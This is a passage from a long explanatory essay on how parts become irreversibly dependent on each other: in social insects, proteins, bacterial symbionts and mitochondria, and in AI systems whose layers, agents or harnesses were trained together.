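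Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, compared mating in 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants. They concluded that queens originally mated with one male in all eight lineages they studied and that multiple mating evolved later. This is weaker support for Boomsma if single mating was already common among solitary ancestors. If half of those ancestors mated only once, the probability that all eight lineages would start with single mating by chance is 0.4%, but if nine in ten did, it is 43%.

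Monogamy would explain how permanent castes could evolve, but not why they should be permanent. Boomsma and Gawne explain their permanence through development. They argue that once queens and workers grow through separate, genetically fixed pathways and every member belongs to one caste for life, a lineage may lose or modify a caste but will not return to its ancestral way of life. In their view, ants, higher termites, vespine wasps (yellowjackets and hornets) and a group of bees that includes honeybees and bumblebees have passed this point, but sweat bees have not.

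### Sweat bees that returned to solitary life

About 800 of the roughly 4,500 species of sweat bee are eusocial, according to *The Significance of Genetic Relatedness and Nest Sharing on the Worker‐Worker Similarity*. Many of the solitary species have eusocial ancestors. In 2007, Chenoweth and colleagues cited earlier studies that inferred three origins of eusociality in these bees, about 20–22 million years ago, and as many as 12 losses. Jones and colleagues give two origins and 12 losses.

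The number of origins fell because biologists now think that the large groups *Halictus* and *Lasioglossum* inherited eusociality from a shared ancestor. This does not make losses rarer, because if the ancestor was eusocial, any solitary lineage that branched off between the two groups must also have lost the trait. The exact count still depends on how easily the model allows lineages to gain and lose eusociality, as it does for multicellularity in cyanobacteria.

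Living species show how small the step between solitary and eusocial life can be. *Limited social plasticity in the socially polymorphic sweat bee Lasioglossum calceatum* describes a species with both eusocial and solitary populations. In spring, each mated female digs a burrow and seals her first offspring into separate cells with food. The daughters in solitary populations mate, hibernate and start their own nests the next year, while at least some of those in eusocial populations stay and help rear a second brood.

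This second way of life seems to be possible only where the season is long enough. Suppose a brood takes eight weeks to develop. In a 20-week season, daughters from the first brood can help raise a second, but a 12-week season leaves no time for a second brood. A female that produced workers in the shorter season would waste her only chance to reproduce that year.

Some of the difference between populations of *L. calceatum* appears to be inherited. When researchers moved females from a solitary northern population to a southern site where the local bees were eusocial, most of their nests remained solitary. The northern bees may therefore be partway through losing eusociality, although they could also have kept some ability to switch.

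Jones and colleagues compared 19 bee species, including six lineages that had independently returned to solitary life, to look for genetic traces of such losses. They found 443 genes on which selection had weakened in these lineages, so that harmful mutations were more likely to persist. No gene showed signs of selection for new changes in all six. Returning to solitary life apparently did not require the same new adaptation each time, which is what one would expect if workers had never lost the ability to live alone.

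Recently evolved genes were the most likely to come under weaker selection after eusociality was lost. Some of them may have been useful mainly in colonies. If these genes continue to deteriorate, it could become harder for a solitary lineage to evolve eusociality again. Yeasts have similarly lost genes that their filamentous ancestors used.

### Social for 40 million years without fixed castes

Sweat bees seem to support the idea that a fixed worker caste is the point of no return, since they have no such caste and have often gone back to solitary life. Allodapine bees are a counterexample. Their colonies rarely have more than ten females, and in nearly all species every female can nest and reproduce alone. Chenoweth and colleagues estimate that the group has been social for at least 40 million years, yet they found no species that had gone back to a purely solitary life.

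One African species, *Halterapis nigrinervis*, had looked like an exception, but only on the evidence of 11 nests. Chenoweth and colleagues collected 52 nests and found more than one adult female in 28 of them. Nests with two females contained an average of 2.13 young, compared with 0.75 in nests with one. Females sharing a nest also differed in ovary development, which suggests that they did not reproduce equally.

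The other 24 nests had a single female, so allodapine bees can live alone. Chenoweth and colleagues think the way these bees rear their young keeps solitary life from taking over. A sweat bee seals each larva in a cell with all the food it needs, whereas allodapine larvae grow together in an open tunnel and need repeated feeding. When a lone mother leaves to find food, nothing protects them from predators, and if she dies, the youngest starve.

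Solitary allodapines arise all the time and sometimes rear young, but they do worse than groups. Their disadvantage comes from the open nest and need not involve any mutation that damaged their ability to live alone. It could disappear if a lineage began to seal its larvae in cells or moved somewhere with few predators. The evidence is limited because all allodapines share one social ancestor and may have some other feature that prevents reversion. But it shows that social living can persist for tens of millions of years without permanent castes.

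Chenoweth and colleagues suggest that the same explanation may apply to ants, termites and social wasps, which also rear their young in the open or in unsealed cells. They point out that in many ant species the queen rears her first workers without help, leaving the nest to find food. Every colony of these species begins with a solitary female, just as most animal bodies begin with a single cell.

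This does not quite show that an ant could live as a solitary species. The first workers in a new colony are usually small, whereas a solitary female would have to rear full-sized daughters that could mate and found nests. If one such daughter needed as much food as ten small workers, a queen that could rear only five workers before winter would leave no successor. Researchers could test for this obstacle by removing workers as they emerged and seeing whether the queen ever reared a new queen alone.

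### What the absence of reversions shows

No ant, termite or vespine wasp is known to have returned to solitary life. The record is less clear for the bees that Boomsma and Gawne place beyond the threshold, because their close relatives include the orchid bees, which do not form colonies with permanent castes. *Recombination, chromosome number and eusociality in the Hymenoptera* mentions a family tree that suggests orchid bees lost eusociality, but describes this as controversial. Even if orchid bees did lose it, their ancestors might have had workers that could still mate, and the loss would then resemble those in sweat bees.

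Assumptions about reversibility have also influenced how biologists reconstruct the history of these bees. Some early DNA studies placed honeybees and stingless bees on separate branches, which meant that either both groups had evolved advanced colonies independently, or a common ancestor had them and its other descendants lost them. The two explanations required equally few changes, but researchers preferred separate origins because queens that depend on workers seemed unlikely to become solitary. That may well be right, but a history chosen for this reason is not evidence that reversals do not happen.

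Boomsma and Gawne also make irreversibility part of their definition of a major transition. They avoid circularity by adding a physical criterion, lifelong castes for all members, which biologists can check without knowing whether the lineage ever reverted. A solitary species descended from ancestors with such castes would refute their claim that these transitions are irreversible.

Ants have existed for far longer than eusocial sweat bees and include thousands of species, but none has returned to solitary life, so the rate of reversion must be very low. However, fixed castes usually occur together with large colonies, helpless larvae and specialised queens. Any of these features could put solitary individuals at a disadvantage, and family trees alone cannot separate their effects.

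Chenoweth and colleagues note that some gall-forming thrips and aphids lost their soldiers and, with them, their eusociality. These cases count against the broad idea that a colony can never lose eusociality once any of its members have bodies specialised for helping. They are still consistent with Boomsma and Gawne's criterion, because other members of these colonies could breed.

### Parasitic ants without workers

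Some ant species have lost their worker caste. Their queens enter colonies of another species and lay eggs there. The host's workers rear the parasite's young, all of which become queens or males. *Recombination, chromosome number and eusociality in the Hymenoptera* links most apparent losses of eusociality in ants, bees and wasps to this kind of parasitism.

A parasitic ant queen no longer needs workers of her own, but if her host species died out, her descendants would have no workers to feed their larvae. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* compares these ants with contagious cancers. Boomsma and Gawne make a related comparison with myxozoans, parasites that became simpler but not independent.

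Losing workers is probably much easier than regaining independence. A mutation that makes every female larva develop as a queen would ruin an ordinary colony, which would soon have nobody to gather food. In a parasite that lives in a host colony, the same mutation can be an advantage because all the parasite's young become breeders. A solitary ant would have to feed and guard its larvae by itself, but selection does not maintain these abilities in a parasite while the host's workers do both jobs. A parasitic lineage may therefore become even less able to live independently after it loses its workers.

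Other ants lost the queen caste instead. Chenoweth and colleagues mention several lineages in which all females can now mate and reproduce, yet none of these species became solitary. This is evidence against Boomsma and Gawne's claim that no lineage beyond the threshold has gone back to having members that could either breed or help. It also suggests that these ants stay in colonies for some reason other than workers' inability to mate, such as the benefits of shared defence and care.

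### Worker form or worker sterility

Biologists also disagree about which change completes the transition. Abel Bernadou, Boris Kramer and Judith Korb, in a chapter of *Social evolution and the what, when, why and how* (Nonacs, Helanterä and Kapheim, 2023), argue that a transition is complete only when workers are sterile. Until then, a worker can have its own offspring, so its interests can differ from the colony's. By this standard, higher termites and a few groups of ants qualify, but honeybees do not because their workers can lay male eggs.

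Korb and colleagues support their case with termites whose workers have a distinct form and can no longer develop wings. These workers cannot fly off to found a colony, but they can still breed in the nest where they were born. A worker with a specialised body has therefore not always given up reproduction.

Ant lineages can also lose worker sterility. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* infers 17 gains and 20 losses. A lineage whose workers regain the ability to lay eggs has reversed the change that Bernadou and colleagues consider decisive, but it has not become solitary, and if its workers still cannot mate, they can produce only sons.

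Both criteria leave out the queen, who matters to whether a species can return to solitary life. She already mates and lays eggs, so even if every worker were sterile, she could found a solitary lineage if she could feed herself and rear fertile daughters. A honeybee worker's ability to lay eggs that develop into males, however, would not help the species live without colonies.

Bourke doubts that there was a single threshold. Bumblebee and vespine wasp workers still have the organ that stores sperm, although they do not normally mate, and few ants have workers that lack ovaries. Bourke suggests that workers lost their reproductive abilities in steps, perhaps the ability to mate first and the ovaries much later.

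Colony size could have driven these steps. If a nest's four workers are equally likely to replace a dead queen, each has a 25% chance, so the ability to mate is worth keeping. In a nest of 1,000 workers, the chance is 0.1%. Workers that put less into their own reproduction and more into the colony would then do better, and the colony could grow further. Bourke argues that this feedback could keep the benefits of helping high for many generations, even in a variable environment.

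Boomsma's account of the steps has changed. In 2018, Boomsma and Gawne wrote that differences in behaviour between breeders and helpers always came before physical castes. In a later book that Bourke reviews, Boomsma argued that castes evolved directly from closed families, not from societies in which helpers could still mate with outsiders. If that is right, the ancestors of ants may never have gone through a stage like that of today's sweat bees, and we could learn little about how ants lost the ability to live alone from how easily sweat bees return to living alone.

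*A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees* gives some support to the idea of a sudden change. The xylocopines, which include the allodapines, have lived socially since the age of the dinosaurs but evolved true worker castes only twice. In one of these cases, the Australian bee *Exoneurella tridentata*, large colonies seem to have appeared abruptly, in a harsh habitat where females had little chance of founding nests elsewhere. Females may therefore have had poor prospects outside the nest before workers lost the ability to breed.

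## Symbionts and protein complexes: dependence through lost functions

An ant colony may have benefited from its workers losing the ability to mate. But parts can also become unable to separate even when the whole gains nothing. The smallest known examples are proteins. Most proteins work while attached to other proteins, often copies of themselves.

### Proteins that cannot separate

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids. Some amino acids attract water, while others repel it and usually lie inside the fold. A mutation that puts more water-repelling amino acids on the surface can make the protein unstable or cause it to clump, so selection tends to remove such mutations. But when two proteins bind, the surfaces where they touch no longer face water. Water-repelling amino acids can then build up there without doing harm unless the proteins separate.

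Hochberg, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes*, studied this process in the steroid hormone receptors, the family that includes the receptor Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton could not return to its ancestral function. Oestrogen receptors form pairs, as did the ancestor of the family, which existed more than 500 million years ago. Hochberg and colleagues inferred the ancestor's sequence from those of living species and made the protein in the laboratory. Pairing did not detectably affect how well the protein functioned, but exposing the surface that pairing normally hides made it less stable and caused it to clump.

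One branch of the family did stop pairing in this way. In the receptors for hormones such as cortisol and testosterone, an extra tail on the same protein folds over the old contact surface and shields it from water. Shielding was the only thing a partner provided, so these receptors could do without one. When Hochberg and colleagues removed the tail from the ancestor of this branch, the protein did not go back to forming pairs, and they describe the tail as entrenched too.

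Each step of the ratchet is reversible, since a mutation can always replace a water-repelling amino acid with another kind. A return to independence is unlikely because few combinations of amino acids allow it. Suppose a contact surface has 20 positions, mutation alone would make each one water-repelling half the time, and a protein on its own could tolerate at most four water-repelling positions. Once the surface has had time to change freely, the chance that its current state would allow separation is about one in 170.

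Hochberg and colleagues found signs of this kind of entrenchment in most complexes in a database of hundreds of protein families. In the University of Chicago's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020), Hochberg said the receptors' useless complexity had become entrenched "essentially forever".

The histories of other proteins support a weaker claim. In *Cellular location shapes quaternary structure of enzymes*, Abrusán and Zelezniak (2024) reconstructed the evolution of 311 enzyme families. Single proteins often evolved into complexes, and complexes returned to single proteins much less often, though some did. Complexes gained and lost additional subunits at similar rates, so a complex of four could fairly easily become a complex of two.

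Useful complexes would rarely disappear even without a ratchet. Abrusán and Zelezniak tried to separate the two explanations by studying enzymes that work outside the cell, where forming complexes seems to be harder or less beneficial. About 70% of these enzymes are single proteins, compared with about 30% inside the cell. If complexes were easy to lose, many of these single proteins should descend from complexes, but most descend from other single proteins. This fits the ratchet, but the test covered only about 40 families, and few of those had a complex as their ancestor.

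### Constructive neutral evolution

The hydrophobic ratchet is an example of constructive neutral evolution, a theory that the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus set out in 1999. The theory describes how neutral mutations, which do not affect fitness but can still spread through a population by chance, can make one component depend on another.

Suppose protein A does a job by itself and happens to bind protein B. The binding is not needed, and *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* calls this kind of surplus "excess capacity". A mutation that damages A's ability to work alone then does no harm, because B holds A in a working shape. If the mutation spreads by chance, A can no longer work without B. Mutations that damage a function are much more common than mutations that restore it, so A is more likely to become even more dependent on B than to regain its independence.

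Unlike type 1 ratcheting, this process could continue even in a group that has stopped improving.

Després, Dubé and colleagues (2024), in *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication*, tested whether two genes could come to depend on each other in this way. They used a yeast enzyme made of two identical proteins encoded by one gene. If the gene is duplicated, the copies can mutate separately. A mutation in one copy may stop its protein from pairing successfully with itself, while a matching change in the other copy lets the two versions work together. Once both copies have changed, the cell needs both genes to do what one did before. The results imply that at least 207 such pairs could evolve from this enzyme.

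Genes that duplicated naturally can depend on each other in a similar way. Kwon reports in *Duplicated genes may reduce resilience in yeast* that losing one copy sometimes disables the other, although biologists had often thought of duplicates as backups.

The first step, in which proteins begin to bind to each other, is easy. In *Simple mechanisms for the evolution of protein complexity*, Pillai, Hochberg and Thornton review an experiment on 12 unrelated proteins that already formed small complexes. Changing at most three amino acids in each protein made all 12 assemble into long fibres, and a single change was enough for four of them. Most new attachments like these are probably harmful, as in sickle-cell disease, where haemoglobin forms fibres. Pillai and colleagues suggest that selection against harmful attachments is the main limit on how complex protein structures become.

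But neutral change is slow. On average, neutral mutations replace the original gene at the same rate as they arise, regardless of population size. If a mutation that disables a gene arises once in a million cell divisions, a lineage that no longer needs the gene will keep it for about a million generations on average. Dependence between whole organisms has sometimes developed much faster.

### Jeon's amoebae

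In 1966, the biologist Kwang Jeon noticed that bacteria had infected one of his laboratory strains of *Amoeba proteus*, a large single-celled predator. Each amoeba contained tens of thousands of bacteria. The infected amoebae grew slowly and many died, but Jeon kept the survivors, which recovered over the following years while still carrying the bacteria.

Jeon then tested whether the amoebae could still live without the bacteria by swapping nuclei between infected and uninfected strains, which is possible because amoebae are large. Nuclei from uninfected amoebae worked in infected cells, but a nucleus from the infected strain could not sustain an uninfected cell unless Jeon also injected some of the bacteria. The infected strain's nucleus had evidently come to depend on something that the bacteria did or made.

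Heating the infected amoebae also showed that they depended on the bacteria. At about 26 °C, a temperature that uninfected amoebae tolerated, both the bacteria and their hosts died. Jeon estimated that the dependence had developed within about 200 amoeba generations, or 18 months.

That is too fast for the neutral loss of a particular gene, unless very many different mutations could have had the same effect. Selection is a more likely explanation. Most amoebae did badly at first, so the survivors may have been those whose cells had changed in ways that helped them live with the bacteria but left them unable to survive alone. The bacteria may also have altered their hosts directly. In 2004, Taeck Jeon and Kwang Jeon reported that infected amoebae had switched off one gene for making a common cell chemical and were using a second gene instead. The infection had changed how the host used its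 genes, but the amoebae still made the chemical themselves, so the finding does not show what they needed from the bacteria.

Nobody has managed to grow these bacteria outside amoebae, but they may have needed a host before they entered Jeon's cultures, so the experiment is better evidence of the host's dependence than of theirs. Unlike in most cases of symbiosis, Jeon could show that the infected amoebae's ancestors had lived without the bacteria, because he had uninfected amoebae of the same strain.

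### Gene loss in the bacteria of insects

Aphids depend on a much older partner, the bacterium *Buchnera*. They drink plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids that animals cannot make. *Buchnera* lives inside specialised aphid cells and supplies these amino acids. Mothers pass the bacteria to their offspring. *Reductive evolution in bacteria* (Wixon, 2001) describes *Buchnera* as a close relative of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and notes that neither *Buchnera* nor the pea aphid can reproduce without the other.

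The partnership is about 200 million years old, and *Buchnera* has lost most of its genes in that time. The table compares its genome with those of some other bacteria and the human mitochondrion. The figures for *Serratia*, another bacterium that lives in some aphids, come from *Dynamics of Insect–Microbiome Interaction Influence Host and Microbial Symbiont*, and those for the cedar aphid's *Buchnera* come from *The frontier between cell and organelle*.

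| Genome | Millions of DNA letters |
|---|---|
| Free-living *Serratia* | 5.11–5.45 |
| *E. coli*, common laboratory strain | 4.6 |
| *Serratia* living in aphids | 0.65–1.76 |
| *Buchnera*, typical | Less than 0.7 |
| *Buchnera* of the cedar aphid | 0.42 |
| Human mitochondrion | 0.017 |

The cedar aphid's *Buchnera* has only 362 protein-coding genes, compared with about 4,300 in *E. coli*. It still has the genes for copying its DNA and those that serve its host, but it lacks most of the genes a bacterium needs to cope with changing surroundings.

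As in the dog tumour, selection does little to preserve genes that a symbiont no longer needs inside its host, such as those for finding food elsewhere. Bacteria also lose DNA through mutation more often than they gain it, so broken genes eventually disappear.

Small populations make the losses worse. Only some of a mother's bacteria reach each of her offspring, so the population passes through a bottleneck in every insect generation (*Obligate Insect Endosymbionts Exhibit Increased Ortholog Length Variation*). Chance can then spread slightly harmful mutations, including ones in genes the bacteria still use.

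Like the dog tumour, *Buchnera* is subject to Muller's ratchet because it does not exchange DNA with other bacteria. In a population that does exchange DNA, two genomes with different faults can produce one with neither. Without exchange, every descendant inherits all its ancestor's faults, except the rare one that a new mutation repairs. If the individuals with the fewest faults all die or acquire another fault, the lowest number of faults in the population rises, and it can rise again in the same way.

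In 1978, John Haigh calculated roughly how many individuals belong to the best class:

*n* = *N* × e^(−*U*/*s*)

Here *N* is the population size, *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per genome in each generation, and *s* is the amount by which each one reduces fitness. Suppose *U* is 0.01 and *s* is 0.001. A population of 10 million will have about 450 individuals in its best class, and chance is unlikely to eliminate them all soon. In a population of 10,000, the expected number is less than one, so the best class disappears almost immediately.

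Muller's ratchet is a widely accepted explanation for the small genomes of these bacteria, but *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* describes the causes as far from settled. *Twenty-nine newly sequenced genomes and a comprehensive genome dataset* reports that such bacteria tend to lose many genes early and then change little. This pattern suggests that they first lost mainly genes the host had made unnecessary, and that the loss slowed once few of these were left, because selection still protects most of the others.

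*Sodalis glossinidius*, a bacterium that lives in tsetse flies, is at an earlier stage of losing its independence than *Buchnera*, which lives in aphids. *Metabolic Networks of Sodalis glossinidius* describes a sequence in which many genes stop working but remain in the genome, which later shrinks until the bacterium cannot function outside its host. *Sodalis* has nearly 1,000 of these broken genes in a genome of about 4.2 million letters. Researchers can still grow it in the laboratory, but only with rich nutrients. Nobody has kept *Buchnera* growing for long outside aphids.

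A single mutation could sometimes restore a broken gene that is still present. Once the gene is gone, the bacterium would have to acquire it from another species, and a bacterium sealed inside an insect cell rarely encounters other species. A free-living form of *Buchnera* therefore cannot arise by any likely series of mutations, and a *Buchnera* cell that left its host would die even without competitors.

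### The Black Queen hypothesis

Bacteria can also lose functions because selection favours the loss. In 2012, Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed the Black Queen hypothesis, named after the queen of spades, which players of Hearts try to avoid. Some functions take a lot of a cell's resources but benefit every cell nearby. If its neighbours already perform such a function, a cell that loses it saves those resources and still gets the benefit.

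Their main example was *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny ocean cyanobacterium whose ancestors may have formed filaments. It lacks the usual enzyme for breaking down hydrogen peroxide, which is present in seawater and can kill it. Other microbes remove enough peroxide to protect it, and in the laboratory it grows much better with them. *Prochlorococcus* has a small genome, but its populations are so large that Muller's ratchet should have little effect, so its gene losses need another explanation.

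A gene can disappear from a population much faster when selection favors its loss than when the loss is neutral. Suppose again that a mutation disabling a gene arises once in a million divisions, and that cells without the gene grow 1% faster. In a very large population, cells without the gene could make up 99% of the population within about 1,400 generations. If the loss brought no advantage, the same change would take millions of generations.

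A loss of this kind is closer to type 1 ratcheting than the decay of *Buchnera* is, but it has a limit. If every cell stopped removing peroxide, all would suffer, and any cell that still had the enzyme would do better than the rest. Some members must therefore keep removing peroxide, and they don't depend on the others for that.

W. Ford Doolittle and Tyler Brunet have suggested a neutral counterpart to the Black Queen hypothesis, the "Gray Queen", in which microbes lose functions that neighbours supply even though the loss saves them nothing. Both processes could produce the same dependent community. Comparing the fitness of cells with and without the gene while their neighbours are present would help to distinguish the two. Lost functions are easier to regain in the sea than inside an insect, because marine bacteria can pick up genes from other species and selection can spread those genes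 quickly.

### Genes that moved to the nucleus

Mitochondria lost even more of their genes than *Buchnera*, but many of those genes still exist in the cell's nucleus. The human mitochondrion has genes for only 13 proteins. More than 1,000 other mitochondrial proteins come from genes in the nucleus, some of them inherited from the mitochondrion's bacterial ancestor. The cell makes these proteins outside the mitochondrion and imports them into it.

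A transfer begins when a mitochondrion breaks open and some of its DNA enters the nucleus. The cell can survive the loss because it usually has other mitochondria. Most of the DNA that reaches the nucleus does nothing. To replace the original gene, a copy must land where the cell can read it and gain a signal that directs its protein into the mitochondria. Both copies work for a while, and then mutation may disable either one.

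Living plants show this intermediate stage. In 1999, Keith Adams and colleagues compared copies of the gene *cox2* in the bean family. Some species had working copies in both the mitochondrion and the nucleus, while others had lost the use of one or the other. Either copy can fail, but the outcome favours the nucleus over time because the mitochondrion can replace a failed nuclear copy, whereas the transfer is complete once the mitochondrial copy fails and disappears. Even if the nuclear copy failed first nine times out of ten, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts would end with the gene only in the nucleus.

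DNA also moves much more easily from mitochondria to the nucleus than back. In 1990, Peter Thorsness and Thomas Fox put a marker gene into yeast mitochondria and found that it reached the nucleus in about one in 50,000 cells per generation. Movement from the nucleus to the mitochondria was at least 100,000 times rarer. The transfer of a working gene is far less common than the movement of DNA they measured, but the difference between the two directions helps explain why genes seldom return.

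Selection may add to the imbalance, because nuclear genes can recombine during sexual reproduction, which protects them from Muller's ratchet. In animals, the mitochondrial genetic code has changed slightly, so that a sequence that codes for an amino acid in the mitochondrion is a stop signal in the rest of the cell. A gene moved in either direction would often produce a faulty protein. This may be one reason why the last 13 protein-coding genes have stayed in the mitochondrion. Another may be that some of their proteins strongly repel water and could be hard to import.

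A mitochondrion outside a cell could not rebuild itself, because the genes for most of its proteins are in the cell's nucleus. The host has these genes and can also use their products outside the mitochondrion.

### Hosts that changed partners

Hosts have sometimes escaped from a decaying symbiont by acquiring another. The older symbiont becomes dispensable if the newcomer takes over enough of its work. The cedar aphid, however, needs both *Buchnera* and *Serratia* bacteria to make the amino acid tryptophan. María José Gosalbes and colleagues found in 2008 that *Buchnera*, which can no longer make tryptophan by itself, carries out the first step and *Serratia* does the rest.

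Ryuichi Koga and colleagues showed in 2003 that one symbiont can replace another within a few generations. They used an antibiotic to remove *Buchnera* from pea aphids that also carried *Serratia*. The *Serratia* moved into the cells where *Buchnera* had lived, and the aphids survived and reproduced, although they had far fewer young than normal aphids. Aphids without either bacterium left almost no offspring. Aphids relying on *Serratia* would therefore compete poorly with normal aphids, but their lineage could survive long enough for the new partnership to improve.

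Complete replacements have also occurred in nature. Some aphids have a fungus in place of *Buchnera*. Several lineages of cicadas replaced an ancient bacterium called *Hodgkinia* with fungi, and in 2018 Yu Matsuura and colleagues traced these fungi to parasites that infect and kill cicadas. A newly acquired symbiont still has most of its genes and can take on many tasks. But if its descendants stay inside the insect, they too will start to lose genes they do not use, and the host may eventually need another replacement.

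An insect that swaps one symbiont for another still depends on a symbiont, but a change of diet can remove the need. Most leafhoppers drink sap and rely on bacteria for nutrients. One large group, the typhlocybines, eats the contents of leaf cells, which are more nutritious than sap. Typhlocybines have no such bacteria, though their ancestors probably did.

Even mitochondria are not indispensable to every host. In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled eukaryote from the gut of a chinchilla, had no mitochondria and none of the genes that normally maintain them. Its relatives have mitochondria, so its ancestors must have lost them. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets energy by breaking down sugars and an amino acid in the main body of the cell.

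Many other eukaryotes live without oxygen, but nearly all of them keep reduced mitochondria. One reason is that mitochondria usually help to make iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins contain. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for making these clusters elsewhere in the cell. A relative has the same bacterial system but still has reduced mitochondria, which suggests that the lineage acquired the substitute before it lost its mitochondria. Similarly, the tail on the steroid receptors took over the shielding that a partner had provided.

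The host in these cases had to replace only what its partner still did. For an aphid, that is mainly supplying amino acids, and for the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* it was perhaps a single essential task. To live alone, the partner would have to replace everything the host did. *Pelagibacter*, an ocean bacterium with one of the smallest genomes of any free-living cell, has about 1,350 protein-coding genes, nearly 1,000 more than the cedar aphid's *Buchnera*. Even if *Buchnera* gained that many genes, it could not live alone unless they worked together and with the genes it already has.

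Hosts do not always replace a failing symbiont in time, however. An aphid that loses *Buchnera* cannot wait for a new partner to evolve, and a lineage may die out if its symbiont decays before a substitute arrives. Biologists see the insects that acquired replacements but seldom have any record of those that did not, so replacement probably looks easier than it was.

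## AI systems whose parts were trained together

Aphids and *Buchnera* have had about 200 million years to become dependent on each other, but the parts of an AI system can do so within one training run, when developers adjust them together to improve their joint performance. Researchers can measure this dependence by removing a part, replacing it or running it alone, and seeing how far performance falls.

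A drop in performance when a part is separated from its partners shows type 1 ratcheting only if the part also performs worse alone than it did before joint training. Many parts of AI systems never worked alone, so separating them would not be a reversion.

### Layers, inputs and partners

A neural network processes data in layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when lower layers lose the upper layers they were trained with. They trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 500 categories, and it classified 62.5% of new images correctly. They then froze some of the lower layers, replaced all the layers above them with untrained ones, and trained those on the same task.

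Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers of a trained network and retrained the upper layers from scratch on the same task. The network recovered fully when they froze only the first one or two layers. It did worse than the original when they froze three to six, and the loss was greatest at four and five. A good set of upper layers existed, since the original network had one. But features in neighbouring layers had developed together, and training could not find upper layers that matched while the lower ones were frozen. The loss disappeared when the researchers let all the layers change.

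Whole models can become entangled in a similar way. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on the long-term upkeep of machine-learning products, sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so a change to one input can make the other weights wrong.

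An error in one model can become entrenched when a second model learns to compensate for it, because fixing the error then makes the second model wrong. Suppose one model overestimates every delivery time by ten minutes, and a second model that uses its output learns to subtract ten. If engineers fix the first model, the second model's estimates will be ten minutes too low. Sculley and colleagues warn that in a chain of such corrections, improving any single model can make the whole system worse. They give examples but no measurements of how often this happens.

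Agents that learn together can also develop private conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine. If each then plays with a stranger who settled on one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which strangers can coordinate on because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

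The same thing happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them. Agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

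Hu and colleagues prevented many of these conventions by randomly relabelling the colours for each agent during training. The agents' score with strangers rose to 15.32, and to 22.07 when they also had to predict which cards were playable. Their score with familiar partners stayed at about 24, so they had gained almost nothing from conventions that only those partners understood.

Later results vary with the task. In *NestRL* (2026), agents that had adapted to each other succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with new ones. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that simulated drivers from separate training runs did about as well with one another as with their own partners. None of these agents were language models, which may share more conventions because they learn from similar human text. In a small Hanabi test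 in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams that mixed two language models scored between the levels the models reached separately. Those models had not trained together, so the test does not show how joint training would affect them.

### Language models and their harnesses

A language model acting as an agent needs software that describes the task, provides tools and carries out the model's actions. Developers call this software a harness, and they often train a model inside one. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model can come to rely on the harness's format for actions, its ordering of earlier messages, and its cues for when to reflect or stop.

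Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, measured how specific this learning can be. They trained a small model to complete tasks on web pages, and it succeeded 85.0% of the time. When they reversed the order of the fields in each page description, success fell to 19.2%, even though the information, the available actions and the best choice at every step stayed the same. Presenting the menu of actions as a list barely changed the success rate, which was 86.0%.

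In another test, they moved the model to a harness that allowed two clicks at once. It did worse at first, but after further training there it did better than it had in the old harness. During that training, its score in the old harness, which combines success with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, fell. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to type 1 ratcheting, since the same training helped in one setting and harmed in the other. But the model had trained in the old harness first, so it may only have lost some of what it had gained there.

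Training in one harness can also help in others. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that a model trained only in a harness called ZeroClaw improved in two unfamiliar harnesses, with scores rising from 11.4 to 14.7 and from 12.2 to 16.8. A version trained in all three improved more, reaching 20.9 and 32.5 in the same two harnesses.

Some developers now vary the harness deliberately. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training across many small harnesses so that a model's way of solving problems does not depend on any one of them. However, *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), a controlled study, found that agents that practiced in several harnesses did not perform significantly better in a new one than agents trained more simply on example solutions.

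Other researchers compare finished models in different harnesses. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four models with four harnesses and analysed 52,168 runs, including some with other systems. On a test that simulates several days of office work, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.36 in one harness and 11.96 in another. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code, a harness from the same company, and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex.

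Joint training may not explain such gaps, because a Qwen model from another company also did best in Claude Code, which may simply suit those tasks. Unfamiliar combinations can also score higher than familiar ones. On a test of long documents and plans, Zhang and colleagues found that the MiniMax M3 model scored 87 in Codex, while OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 scored 76 there. To isolate the effect of joint training, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it.

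### Removing experts from a model

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A hospital that needs only medical knowledge might hope to keep the relevant experts and delete the rest.

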